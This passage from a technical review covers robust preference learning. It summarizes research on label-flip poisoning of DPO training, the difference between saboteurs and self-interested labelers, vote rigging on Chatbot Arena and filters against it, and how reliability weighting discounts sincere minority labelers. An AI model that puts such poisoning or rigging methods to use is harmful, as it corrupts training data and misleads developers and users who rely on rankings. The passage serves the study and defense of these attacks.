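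*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes deleting the labels that could do the most harm if reversed, whether or not they look wrong. In DPO with a linear model, reversing a label changes its contribution to the gradient by an amount that depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The learner can therefore rank pairs by potential damage before training and remove the top $K$, where $K$ is the largest number of reversals the method should withstand.

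The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 labels from a public dataset and measured the distance between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest feature differences, deleting those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack steered the model towards a chosen policy, deletion plus a penalty on large changes gave a distance of 0.118, hardly better than 0.130 for the penalty alone. With fewer reversed labels, the defense could do more harm than the attack. Pairs with large feature differences also give the learner the most information about each feature, so deleting them conflicts with the advice to seek good coverage.

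All these defenses need a limit on the number of bad labels. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the learner discards good data if it is too high. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) tries to estimate the contaminated share from the data, which requires an assumption about where the bad labels lie. Other work relaxes the setting instead. *SquareχPO* (2025) covers nonlinear models, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers learning in rounds, against an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to reverse it.

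### Attackers and self-interested labelers

A corruption guarantee makes no assumption about motive. It covers an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels anywhere in the dataset, regardless of how the resulting model affects the attacker. A self-interested labeler, by contrast, controls only their own answers and lies only if doing so produces a model they prefer.

A rule that protects against self-interested labelers does not necessarily protect against saboteurs. Suppose three labelers value formality at +1, +0.5 and −0.2, and the developer sets it to +1 or −1 to match the sign of the median report. If all three report truthfully, the setting is +1 and their total utility is 1.3. If the first labeler instead reports −1, the median becomes −0.2, the setting flips to −1 and the total falls to −1.3. A self-interested labeler would never do this, because their own utility would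 fall from +1 to −1, but a saboteur might.

Robust fitting doesn't give labelers a reason to be honest, because they can still gain from any shift that the bound allows. In the earlier formality example, the second labeler exaggerated by choosing the less formal answer 88% of the time instead of 69%. If every labeler exaggerated that much, about a fifth of all labels would change. The false labels may also fit a single reward function perfectly, in which case trimming would have no basis for removing them.

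### Rigged votes and user ratings

Public voting sites attract people with a stake in the result. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes, and developers want their models to come first. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found, in an offline simulation of the site, that roughly a thousand votes could raise or lower a chosen model's rank if the site had no defenses. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious users. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add further measures, including logins, and estimate that together these make an attack much more expensive.

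Filtering the votes afterwards helps less. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter based on each model's usual win rate against every other model. The filter weakened the manipulation, but the favored model could still climb more than six places in the ranking. Checks for repetitive voting caught crude strategies but missed those that mixed in random votes.

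People who rate replies inside a chatbot are also volunteers the developer didn't choose, and Tay's users showed that a group will exploit a system that learns from them. Cai and Li's filter would probably not stop such a group, because someone who judges ordinary replies carefully and lies only about one political topic will look attentive.

### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

A filter that discards surprising votes also discards sincere ones from people with unusual tastes. The same objection applies to every method here that infers reliability from agreement. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a latent true preference. They say this is a statistical device and need not be an objectively correct answer, but that interpretation doesn't change the calculation.

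Suppose 30% of pairs are matters of taste on which a minority disagrees with everyone else. On the other 70%, all labelers are right 95% of the time. A majority member's estimated accuracy is 95%, which gives a weight of 2.9. A minority member matches the majority on only 5% of the contested pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 68% and their weight is 0.75. Each minority member's vote therefore counts about a quarter as much as a majority member's on every pair, including the 70% on which both are equally accurate.

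If a minority disagrees with the majority about everything, its votes can be counted in reverse. In the earlier example, 80% of labelers give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 20% give them 0, 1 and 2. Shejole and colleagues' model fits these choices perfectly with the majority's rewards and a $\beta$ of −1 for the minority, which the paper calls "adversarial", so each minority vote for C becomes evidence for A. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a reference model that produces all three equally often, the trained policy produces A 55 times as often as C, compared with about 8 times under an ordinary fit that counts everyone equally.

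Fitting separate rewards for each group avoids this. Labelers don't need to say which group they belong to. A careful minority member chooses C over A 88% of the time and a random clicker 50%, so about 13 such choices per person can tell them apart with a 5% chance of error. But in real datasets, the labels are spread thinly over many questions. The face dataset has about 61 comparisons per person, and another that Shejole and colleagues used, on the difficulty of reading passages, has about 19. The developer must also decide how to combine the groups' rewards, which raises the questions about welfare and strategy again. Grouping also can't distinguish a sincere minority from people who have agreed to vote the same way, because both produce the same labels.

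If labelers judge some pairs more than once, the developer can compare each labeler's answers only with that labeler's other answers, which would avoid penalizing careful labelers who hold minority views. But the developer has to plan for these repeats during collection, and Cai and Li point out that a platform can't require its users to repeat their judgments. Selecting for consistency can also change majority verdicts, as it did in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

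Developers can estimate a person's self-consistency without repeating pairs by fitting a reward function to some of the person's labels and checking how well it predicts the rest. This method needs many labels per person and, like repeating pairs, favors people whose preferences are strong or exaggerated.

A more modest fix is to measure reliability only on questions where nearly all careful people agree, as with golden questions, and to give equal weight on the remaining questions to every labeler who passes. In the example with 30% contested pairs, both groups are 95% accurate on the uncontested ones, so they would get the same weight. Someone still has to decide which questions are matters of taste, and disagreement in the data is an imperfect guide because careless labelers also disagree. Dropping disputed pairs doesn't avoid this decision. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method treated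 29% of pairs as ties and discarded them, up from 12%. On any topic that loses most of its pairs this way, the model has to extrapolate from questions on which people agreed.
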